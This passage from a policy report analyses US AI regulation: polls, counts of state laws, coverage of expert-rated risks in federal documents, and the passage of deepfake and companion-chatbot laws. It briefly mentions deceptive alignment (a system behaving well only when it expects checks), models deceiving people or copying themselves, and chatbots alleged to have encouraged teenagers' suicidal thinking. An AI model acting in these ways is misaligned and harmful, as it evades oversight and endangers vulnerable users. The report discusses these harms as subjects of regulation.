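The bans came last even though they address some of the most widely reported harms, which suggests that vivid cases alone don't determine what people want. People may have worried about how a ban would work, or preferred to let parents decide, which would explain the popularity of parental controls. Safety testing, which matters more for frontier models, was about ten points more popular than the bans. Legislators who pass chatbot rules and neglect testing can't justify this by what these voters said they wanted.

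Americans are also reluctant to stop AI development. Thirty percent in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

AI researchers are more opposed than the public to banning AI that could have feelings and perceptions of its own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about such systems in May 2024. Sixty-six percent of researchers disagreed with a government ban. Among the public, 41 percent disagreed and 31 percent were in favour. Sixty-six percent of the public wanted regulation immediately, compared with 41 percent of researchers. Very few people in either group had probably thought much about regulating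 conscious machines, so these results are only a rough guide to their views on other AI. But they fit the wider pattern, in which the public wants rules sooner than AI researchers do but still hesitates to support bans.

An experiment can measure trade-offs better than an ordinary poll. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Britain, pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war, and asked which they preferred. Each proposal prioritized either safety or innovation, put government or technology firms in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers varied the features at random so they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

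Safety mattered most. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, or about 56 percent against 44 percent. This understates their preference, because some pairs contained two proposals with the same priority. If half of the pairs did, as one would expect from independent random draws, and p is the share who chose safety when the two proposals differed, then

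0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × p ≈ 0.56

and p is about 0.62. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 86 percent who supported safety standards in the Quinnipiac poll. It is closer to the 67 percent in Iowa and Ohio, where the question also set safety against something else of value.

People also preferred government to self-regulation, but the gap was only about a quarter as large. By the same calculation, roughly 53 percent chose government when the proposals differed on who was in charge. Americans preferred government to firms and were among the keenest on safety, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. For AI at work, people across the seven countries were indifferent between government and companies.

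Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and more on government control. Most legislators belong to this group. If they share its outlook, they may be more willing than their constituents to set up a regulator, but less willing to let it slow the industry down.

### Whether distrust changes the choice of rule

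The surveys contain little evidence that distrust of government turns people away from agencies and towards bans or the right to sue. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no significant difference to how far people agreed that AI requires regulation. Voters in Iowa and Ohio gave government safety testing more support than bans, even though most Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI well.

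Comparing the parties gives another rough test of whether distrust of the government reduces support for AI regulation. McClain and colleagues report that in 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A Democrat was president at the time, which may explain part of the difference. Yet 55 percent of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than about too much, only nine points fewer than Democrats. Many people evidently want the government to regulate AI even though they expect it to do so badly.

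More surprisingly, trust in technology firms had no significant effect on support for regulation in the seven-country survey either. People were more likely to want AI regulated if they thought it was risky or knew more about it. These results count against the view that distrust of companies drives demand for safety laws, because fear of the technology seems to matter more.

The result does not disprove that view. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with the same perception of AI's risks. If distrust of companies makes people want regulation by making AI seem riskier, this comparison would hide the effect of distrust. Support was also high almost everywhere, which leaves little variation to explain. And distrust might influence which politicians people punish without changing how they answer a general question about regulation.

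The experiment did not ask people to choose between an agency, a ban and a right to sue, so it can't show which of these a distrustful person prefers. A better test would describe one rule, such as mandatory safety tests for frontier models, and randomly vary who enforces it: a federal agency, a state attorney general, an independent auditor, or injured people through the courts. If distrust of government leads people to prefer liability, those who trust government least should favour enforcement through lawsuits by the widest margin.

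## Which risks AI laws cover

Whether legislators have acted on the worries that voters and specialists share depends on what their laws cover. Even the number of AI laws is uncertain, because the people counting them disagree about what an AI law is.

### How many AI laws there are

New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which Brennen directs, counted 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026. In November 2025, MultiState, a firm that tracks bills for clients, reported 136 laws among 1,136 bills. After the year ended, its *2025 State of State AI Policy* raised those figures to 144 and 1,208. The latest total for 2026 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves state lawmakers and their staff. It counted 1,539 bills introduced and 280 enacted by late November, according to *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026).

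Much of the difference between the counts comes from how each group defines AI legislation. MultiState's clients follow many subjects, so its list includes driverless cars, facial recognition, study groups and budget items that promote AI. NYU counts data centre laws separately, with 37 for 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only 210 bills because it focuses on rules that affect industry. It leaves out hundreds of other bills that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes, train workers or set up task forces.

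MultiState's counting method also makes bills look a little less successful than they are. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts both copies as introduced but only one law as enacted.

Comparing totals from different sources can therefore show a trend that isn't there. If MultiState's 144 laws for 2025 are set against the 280 that the legislatures' conference counted for 2026, the number seems to have nearly doubled in a year. But NYU used its own count for both years and found 109 laws by July 1, 2026, slightly fewer than the 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted any fell from 39 to 29. The total for the whole of 2026 will be well above 109, since California passed its AI laws later in the year. Legislators are clearly introducing more bills than before, but they may not be enacting more laws.

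### What the state laws require

Only 28 of the 144 AI laws that MultiState counted for 2025 put specific duties on private developers or deployers. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, mostly by punishing the people who make or share them or by letting victims sue. Another 22 applied only to government agencies, and 27 imposed no duty on anyone.

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reported from MultiState's earlier figures that 26 of the 136 laws directly regulated AI companies. That count is too high, because MultiState classed 16 of the 26 as rules for businesses that use AI, among them health insurers, a food delivery service and public utilities. The other ten applied to developers, but some were very narrow. Oregon's, for example, stops anything that isn't human from using a nurse's title.

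Of the 2025 laws, 67 covered deepfakes and only two, in California and New York, required frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risk. But the number of laws is a poor measure of protection. Each state has to amend its own criminal code to punish a deepfake, and Hayden notes that 45 states have updated their laws on child sexual abuse images to include those made with AI. A single state's frontier law, however, can bind every large developer that does business there. The difference in counts therefore does not by itself show that legislators respond to visible harm (harm that has already happened to identifiable people and been widely reported) and neglect everything else.

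Hayden also sorted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject, counting some under more than one heading. He found 82 on deepfakes, 69 on consumer protection and ten on chatbots, as well as 43 that spent public money on AI and 20 meant to attract or support the industry. Thirty of the deepfake laws concerned political advertising rather than sexual images. Public fear could explain those thirty, but so could legislators' own fear of being faked in a video, since they run for office too. Hayden concludes that the laws express a growing consensus about how Americans want to govern AI. But he infers what people want from the laws, so his memo can't show that public opinion produced them.

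Discrimination doesn't fit well with the claim that visible harms lead to laws. Wrongful arrests and unfair rejections have identifiable victims, and more than half of both the public and AI experts are highly concerned about biased decisions. Yet MultiState found that none of about a dozen broad bills on the duties of businesses that use AI became law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, but states enacted at least six laws that year restricting health insurers' use of AI. Legislators seem more willing to regulate one industry's use of AI than to impose a general duty that many industries will oppose.

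Federal pressure may also have influenced which subjects states chose. Brennen points out that President Trump's executive order listed child safety among the areas that federal law should leave to the states. Legislators who wanted their laws to survive a federal challenge therefore had a reason to write laws about children and chatbots, whatever voters feared.

### How MIT mapped the federal documents

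The most detailed evidence on coverage concerns federal policy. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 documents, including bills, statutes, executive orders and agency papers, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. They came from AGORA, the public archive of AI laws and policies described earlier. The researchers used classifications from a larger MIT project, which scored each document on the same 24 risks that the panel of 272 experts rated for severity. The scale has three points:

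- 1 means that the document does not mention the risk.
- 2 means a brief mention, of a few sentences at most, with no specific measures.
- 3 means that the document describes measures against the risk and clear procedures for them, usually in a paragraph or more.

A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, did the scoring. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that maintains AGORA, the project chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

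Hung and colleagues use two measures. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that reach the top score. If N documents include m that mention a risk and g that cover it in detail, then

breadth × depth = (m / N) × (g / m) = g / N

Of the 684 documents, 160 mention fraud and scams (a breadth of 23.4 percent), and 62 of those cover the risk in detail (a depth of 38.8 percent). This means 9.1 percent of all documents cover fraud and scams in detail. For misalignment, breadth is 5.6 percent and depth is 26.3 percent, so only 1.5 percent of all documents cover it in detail.

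### Coverage and severity

Hung and colleagues did not compare coverage with how severe the experts thought each risk was, but both studies use the same list of risks, so the comparison is simple to make.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed coverage | Experts' ranking by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 (10.7%) | Outside the top five |
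| Fraud and scams | 160 | 62 (9.1%) | Outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 (7.0%) | Joint first |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 (6.0%) | Joint first |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 (5.8%) | Joint first |
| False information | 91 | 25 (3.7%) | Fifth |
| Overreliance | 82 | 24 (3.5%) | 20th |
| Misalignment | 38 | 10 (1.5%) | Outside the top five |
| Inequality and poorer jobs | 36 | 7 (1.0%) | Outside the top five |
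| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 (0.1%) | Fourth |

The five risks that the experts rated most severe receive detailed coverage in an average of 31 documents, almost the same as the average of 33 for all 24 risks. But coverage of those five ranges from 48 documents on weapons and cyberattacks to one on the concentration of power.

Ten documents on misalignment is very few for a risk that the panel gave about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the category is narrow. A bill requiring developers to test whether a model can deceive people or copy itself would count under dangerous capabilities, even if its sponsor was mainly worried about misalignment, so some of the 40 documents in that category are probably relevant to loss of control.

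If public fear determined what federal officials write about, job losses should be near the top of the table. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet only seven documents deal with inequality and worse employment in any detail. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, gets half as much detailed coverage as weapons and cyberattacks. The category for fraud gives the theory more support, because it also includes blackmail, impersonation and humiliating or sexual images. (An appendix to the study prints the definitions of fraud and of weapons under each other's names. This is apparently a slip, and swapping the two counts would not change the argument.)

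The idea that distrust of companies produces safety rules fits some risks better than others. People who doubt what companies say about their products should want transparency, and 72 documents cover the lack of transparency in detail. That is 44 percent of the documents that mention this risk, one of the highest shares for any risk. People who distrust the heads of AI companies might also want limits on those companies' power, but federal documents hardly address the subject.

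The federal pattern best supports the view that lawmakers and organised interests decide what laws contain. State legislators and federal officials answer to the same public, with the same fears and distrust, yet the states have written mostly about deepfakes and consumer protection, and federal officials mostly about security. The two levels of government have different responsibilities, which can explain this better than public opinion can. National security, a federal responsibility, is the sector that federal documents mention most often, in 415 of the 684.

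The tools officials already have also seem to affect which risks laws cover. Hung and colleagues found that risks which fit an established kind of regulation, such as privacy and computer security, tend to get more attention than others. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, appear in only nine documents, one of which covers them in detail. This lack of coverage is weaker evidence of company influence, since officials may avoid a subject because nobody has shown them how to regulate it.

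Hung and colleagues' own comparison concerns sectors of the economy. The expert panel rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. If v is that rating and s is the share of the documents on a risk that also mention the sector, the gap in attention is

(v − 1) / 4 − s

Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20 percent of the documents on fraud mention finance. A rating of 5 counts as 1, so the gap is 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. Almost every sector has a positive gap because most documents name only a few sectors, so the measure is useful only for ranking sectors. Finance has the largest gap and public administration has one of the smallest, though experts thought public administration less vulnerable than most sectors. Federal officials write a great deal about their own use of AI, which is easier to govern than a bank's, and banks already have regulators.

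### How far to trust the counts

These figures measure which risks get attention more than which risks the law covers. Most documents in the archive are proposals, and a member of Congress can introduce a detailed bill on AI weapons knowing that it will never get a vote. The study also weights every document equally, whether it is a minor provision or a major executive order. One enacted document, for example, is a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a research fellowship and lists AI as a possible subject.

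A document can also describe measures in detail without requiring companies to do anything, because all of the measures may be directed at a government agency. Hung and colleagues give the example of an instruction to draw up a roadmap for security weaknesses, with no criteria for judging the result.

The *MIT AI Governance Map*, an interactive version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's project, covers more than 1,000 documents up to March 2026, including state laws. Its charts can separate enacted documents from proposals, but the project's written findings describe all the documents together. In those findings, the most covered risks are security, governance failure, reliability, privacy and transparency, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the concentration of power are among the least covered. These results closely resemble the federal ones, as expected, since most of the documents are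 federal. The tallies by MultiState and Hayden are better evidence for enacted state law, though neither sorted laws by these 24 risks.

AGORA also leaves out most general law, which matters more for some risks than for others. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI, and antitrust law already limits some kinds of corporate power, so the single document on concentrated power doesn't show that the risk is unregulated. Older statutes are probably less useful against misalignment, because few of their drafters imagined a product that pursues its own goals, but liability law may cover some cases. MultiState's list includes a 2025 California law, AB 316, which stops defendants who built, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 applies to misaligned agents as much as to faulty medical software, but a count of only frontier-model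 laws would leave it out.

The language model that scored the documents is another source of error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage where there is none when a document contains governance-related language, and a systematic check of its accuracy is still under way. Even a low error rate would matter for the rarest subjects. If the model gave the top score for misalignment to 1 percent of the documents that shouldn't have received it, about seven documents would be counted by mistake, and the study reports only ten in total. Errors at this rate would affect the count for weapons and cyberattacks much less.

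Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI, is the least reliable category. It has detailed coverage in 107 documents, more than any other risk. But an earlier version of the project, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned that the model misapplied the term too often for that ranking to be usable. Hung and colleagues used a stricter rule that counts a document only if it explains how governance might fail, but without an independent check, it is hard to know how well the model applied it. Leaving the category out lowers the average for the 19 risks outside the experts' top five from about 34 documents to 30, so it doesn't change the conclusion that severity and coverage are nearly unrelated.

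### A smaller study with a different result

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 well-known instruments by hand and found that alignment and control had the best coverage of any subject, though average scores were low in all the broader categories. The instruments include the European Union's AI Act, international declarations and the safety policies of AI companies. Franklin scored each on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions backed by enforcement, and published the reasons for each score.

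| Category | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic | 0.30 |

The choice of documents probably explains most of the contrast with the MIT project. Franklin selected instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, whereas AGORA includes anything that deals substantively with AI, even training for government purchasing staff. Company policies also raise the average for alignment and control. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each scored 2.3, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. Without the two company policies, the average for the remaining 19 instruments is about 0.91, still slightly higher than for any other category, so the companies'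 promises don't fully account for the result.

Both studies found little coverage of economic harm, even though one examined hundreds of federal documents and the other a handful of famous ones from several countries. Franklin's explanation, which is close to Hung and colleagues', is that officials and companies write about risks they can address with existing tools, such as safety tests and disclosure, and avoid those that would need labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together. Franklin adds that a company has no incentive to write binding rules about its own market power. Franklin's scores are open to challenge because one person assigned them, but on economic harm they agree with the findings of Hung and colleagues' separate project, which used a different method.

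A high score for alignment is also weak evidence of legal force. No voluntary policy scored 3 in any category, since a company can rewrite its own policy, and only 2 percent of the scores by category were 3s. Franklin also lists 11 specific areas of risk with almost no coverage in any of the 21 instruments. One is monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves as its developers want only while it expects them to be checking. An instrument can therefore score well on alignment by requiring safety tests and still omit the kind of misalignment those tests are most likely to miss.

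## How laws on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes passed

If visible harm and distrust of technology companies together lead to laws, sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots should be the clearest examples. In both cases, the best-known victims were teenagers, families campaigned in public, and companies seemed slow to respond. Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes within two years of the first widely reported school cases. By late October 2026, it had not passed a law on companion chatbots, although more than a dozen states had.

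### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023, a boy in Aledo, Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of his 14-year-old classmate Elliston Berry and her friends into fake nudes, which he shared on Snapchat. That month, girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey learned that boys had done much the same to them. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, began to campaign for a law. Berry's family tried for nearly nine months to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after the office of Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, contacted the company.

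Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. The Senate passed it without objection that December, but the session ended before the House voted. The Senate passed it again in February 2025, and Melania Trump, the president's wife, then met Berry and Mani at the Capitol and urged the House to pass it. The House did so in April by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed the bill in May.

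The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Engine, the removal duty took effect in May 2026. Fear of deepfakes is enough to explain the criminal penalty, but the removal duty owes more to distrust, because it is needed only if platforms won't act quickly on their own.

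But the act is weak evidence that distrust can defeat an industry, because Meta, Snap and other large platforms supported it. Removing reported images takes them little work compared with redesigning a product, and few companies want to be seen defending fake nude images of schoolgirls.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) were the main opponents. They argued that 48 hours is too short to check whether a complaint is genuine, so platforms will remove lawful material to be safe. They also argued that the act does little to deter false complaints. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of this abuse, supported the criminal penalty but opposed the removal duty for similar reasons. Trump strengthened their case when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

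These objections barely affected the vote, which was 409 to 2. That margin is compatible with two explanations. Most members may have weighed the objections and disagreed, or, as Kuran and Sunstein's theory suggests, members with doubts may have kept quiet because opposing the bill would have looked callous.

State legislators also had an easy starting point because most states already punished people who shared real intimate images without consent. Some have since gone further. California passed a law in 2025 that lets victims seek up to $250,000 per incident from anyone who knowingly spreads nonconsensual sexual material, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. It also makes companies liable if they keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving notice. Engine expects the next bills to cover AI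 tools, payment processors and cloud providers. Those bills will better show whether legislators will act against companies that object.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Her case became national news only in September 2025, when her family sued the company. By then the parents of two other teenagers had filed suits. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help.

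A death becomes a politically visible harm only if somebody publicises it, and here grieving parents and their lawyers did. Their complaints quoted the conversations at length, which gave legislators something more specific than a general worry about screens. The lawsuits also influenced companies before most of the laws passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill, records that Character.AI barred users under 18 after several suits and that OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued. The courts have established less than the publicity might suggest. A Florida judge let the Setzer case proceed, but it settled before trial.

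### The first two laws

New York acted before the Raine case was public. Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*, announced in May 2025 that the state budget would include rules for companion chatbots, drawn from two bills she first introduced in 2024. She cited recent news stories about the harm chatbots had caused, so publicity played some part. But the rules were among many provisions in the budget, so legislators did not have to fight over them separately in public. This resembles Kingdon's account, in which a specialist prepares a proposal and waits for an opening, more than a response to public outcry.

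In California, State Senator Steve Padilla's bill, SB 243, was already well advanced when the Raines sued in August 2025. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, had twice joined him to campaign for it. The day after the lawsuit, Padilla described Adam Raine's death in a letter to fellow legislators, which the California State Senate (2025) published. He concluded that "Big Tech is not capable of policing itself," citing the two deaths, OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and the company's plans to expand among students. He did not cite any opinion polls.

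Padilla therefore appealed to both fear and distrust, so we can't tell which one persuaded his colleagues. He also argued that Raine's death showed why the bill had to cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, as well as products sold as companions. The final definition does cover them, though it exempts customer service bots, video game characters and some other products. If Culpepper is right, companies usually find it easy to narrow such definitions. Raine's well-publicised death may have made this one harder to narrow, but the letter alone isn't enough evidence to establish that.

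Governor Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. His office presented it as part of a children's safety package that also encouraged innovation (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). The law requires companies to publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. Companies must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

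That same month Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexual conversation. Child safety advocates thought it protected children better than SB 243, according to Route Fifty's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025). Newsom called the behaviour it targeted "abhorrent" but argued that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. His concern was reasonable, because no company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a given kind of sentence.

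The bill's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, instead blamed successful lobbying by the technology industry, in a statement included in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* confirms that lobbyists for OpenAI and industry groups opposed the bill. Newsom may have been both lobbied and sincere. The two bills are useful to compare because the governor, the deaths in the news and the public's distrust were the same for both. Those pressures were enough for notices and crisis procedures, but not for a rule that might have forced companies to withdraw their products from children.

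### Fourteen laws in six months

By July 1, 2026, 14 more states had passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. By Brennen's count, Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in six of them, and Republicans did in eight, so neither party's voters or donors alone can explain the trend. Raine's death alone can't explain it either, because the president's promise not to target state child safety laws also made chatbots a safer subject than most.

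Most of these laws require companies to disclose that their chatbots are not human and to deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Some go much further. According to Engine, Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train an AI system to, among other things, provide emotional support, and allowed people to sue for $150,000 in damages.

Elsewhere companies tried to narrow the bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska with the law Oregon had just passed. The new bills closely resembled Oregon's but limited companies' liability in several ways. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which might have excluded popular products from Meta and Google. They also restricted lawsuits, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Some protections applied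 only if a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that a user was a minor.

Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, also reported that technology companies were trying to exempt some of their main products. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, criticised the rules on minors. It argued that Hawaii's version could force companies to check ages or collect too much data, because they can't confirm that a user is a minor without invading people's privacy. The privacy problem is real, but it has no bearing on whether to exempt chatbots built into larger apps.

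A bill could fail despite public attention. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as failed an Illinois bill on companion chatbots, with crisis procedures and audits twice a year. Illinois legislators passed a law on frontier models in the same session. If visible harm were decisive, one would expect the chatbot bill to pass and the frontier model bill to fail.

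### Stronger laws in California and New York

After Newsom's veto, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, prepared rival ballot measures on chatbots. In January 2026 they replaced them with a joint measure. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups objected to OpenAI helping to write its own rules, and the partners halted the effort. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and another legislator, Buffy Wicks, then built on the joint measure's framework in two parallel bills, one of which became SB 1119.

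The sponsors continued to rely on individual cases. Wicks spoke of parents who had lost children, and Bauer-Kahan said that Raine's death was "not an edge case; it is a warning", according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). The committee analysis used survey data on how many teenagers use companion chatbots (roughly half), but not on what voters wanted. It also drew on a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general asked 13 AI companies to accept independent audits, among other safeguards, and to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue. The second request reflects the distrustful view that a company's safety staff will lose arguments with its sales staff.

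Bargaining continued after the state Senate approved the bill 39 to 0. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed the bill unless it became less prescriptive. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* describes a report that OpenAI's chief executive sought to speak with the governor shortly before the final vote. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Late amendments let families sue in fewer circumstances, though nobody has shown that Altman was responsible. OpenAI endorsed the amended bill, and Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

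New York went further in restricting what a chatbot may say to a child. Gonzalez and Alex Bores sponsored the bill, and Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) credits Attorney General Letitia James with helping to write it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed it unanimously in June. Parts of its text came from AB 1064 and became law in New York a year after California's governor vetoed that bill.

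Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, six days before she stood for re-election on a platform that included reining in large technology companies. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes her as saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped." Hochul evidently thought the law would help her, or at least do no harm, though few voters may choose a governor because of chatbots.

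| | California, 2025 | California, 2026 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI | Notice and regular reminders for known minors, and for adults who might be misled | The 2025 notices remain | Chatbots may not suggest to a child that they are real people |
| Self-harm | Published procedure and referral to crisis services | Safety plans and alerts to parents | Chatbots may not encourage self-harm |
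| Age checks | None, but extra duties towards known minors | Companies must determine users' ages | Several methods, at least one without government ID |
| Reporting and enforcement | Annual reports to the state, and users can sue | Independent audits, and families can sue in some cases | Attorney general can seek damages or a shutdown |

The California law also limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The New York rules (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*) take effect on January 1, 2027. Their broad wording may cause trouble. Policy analyst Justine Gluck asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, the law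 bans flattery, but a tutor that praises a correct answer is not obviously doing anything wrong.

Critics see these laws as a product of misplaced fear. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a technology think tank, that every new technology sets off a reflex to protect children. Ambrose says age checks and bans have already failed on social media, and favours parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead.

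Nobody knows how often chatbots cause serious harm, so it is hard to say whether the fear is out of proportion. The California committee cites an estimate, based on OpenAI's own data, that about 560,000 weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. Some people in any group that large would be ill without ever using a chatbot, so the figure does not show how many the product harmed. Bauer-Kahan's reference to more than 150 children who died from "social media and AI harms" is similarly limited because it combines the two, but it suggests that part of legislators' distrust of chatbot companies began with social media.

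### Why Congress has been slower

Congress has taken up the same cases with less success. In June 2026 the House passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety, by 267 votes to 117, 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under the fast-track procedure it used. One part would require chatbots to identify themselves to users as AI. The version that left committee also called for mental health safeguards and for breaks after three hours of continuous use, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

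Objections to the House's children's online safety package came largely from people who wanted more protection. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that 44 attorneys general feared the package would restrict states' power to enforce stronger laws, although its supporters denied this. The House also left out a duty for platforms to design products with children's safety in mind, which leading senators considered essential.

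Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a separate chatbot bill in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In August, a Senate committee approved four child safety measures, some of which covered chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted a clash with the House package, which several senators had called "toothless". At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

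Chatbot legislation has been delayed even though members of both parties say that chatbots endanger children. The Take It Down Act passed partly because it was narrow and large platforms could accept it. The KIDS Act combined chatbot rules with provisions on older disputes over platform design, age checks and the powers of the states. Public alarm gives legislators a reason to pass something, but it does not settle those disputes.

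### Whether attention helps bills pass

If salience makes an AI bill more likely to succeed, chatbot bills should pass more often than others. Brennen counted 14 laws from more than 100 chatbot bills, a success rate below 14 percent. The rate for all AI bills in 2025 was about 12 percent. At that rate, 100 bills would yield 12 laws, about two fewer than the chatbot bills produced, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

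The result depends heavily on the comparison, however.

| Bills | Laws | Bills introduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, to July 1, 2026 (Brennen) | 14 | More than 100 | Under 14% |
| All AI, 2025 (MultiState) | 144 | 1,208 | 12% |
| All AI, to July 1, 2026 (Brennen's laws, Engine's bills) | 109 | More than 1,500 | About 7% |
| All AI, to late November 2026 (National Conference of State Legislatures) | 280 | 1,539 | 18% |

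Chatbot bills passed at about twice the rate for all AI bills in the third row and at a somewhat lower rate than in the fourth. Neither comparison is fair, because the third row probably understates the general rate, as Brennen's definition of an AI law seems narrower than Engine's definition of an AI bill. The fourth row includes many uncontroversial measures and covers nearly five more months, during which California and New York both signed chatbot laws that Brennen's July count leaves out. Other counts of chatbot bills give similar results to Brennen's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found 98 bills in 34 states early in the year, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that 12 states had enacted laws by midyear.

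Attention may have had a larger effect on how many bills legislators filed. Only two states passed companion chatbot laws in 2025, and a year later legislators in 34 states had proposed them. Filing a bill takes little effort and lets a politician show concern whether or not it passes. A surge of filings can lower the share of bills that pass, because several legislators in one state may introduce competing bills when the state needs only one law. Counting states is therefore more informative than counting bills. If 34 states considered chatbot bills and between 12 and 14 passed one by July, 35 to 41 percent of them acted within about six months.

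Even that figure gives a simple disclosure rule the same weight as the New York law. A better test would compare how often particular provisions, such as audits or the right to sue, survived in chatbot bills and in bills on less publicised uses of AI. It would also need to control for industry opposition, since companies that have accepted notices and crisis procedures may resist a similar burden elsewhere.

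## How laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models passed

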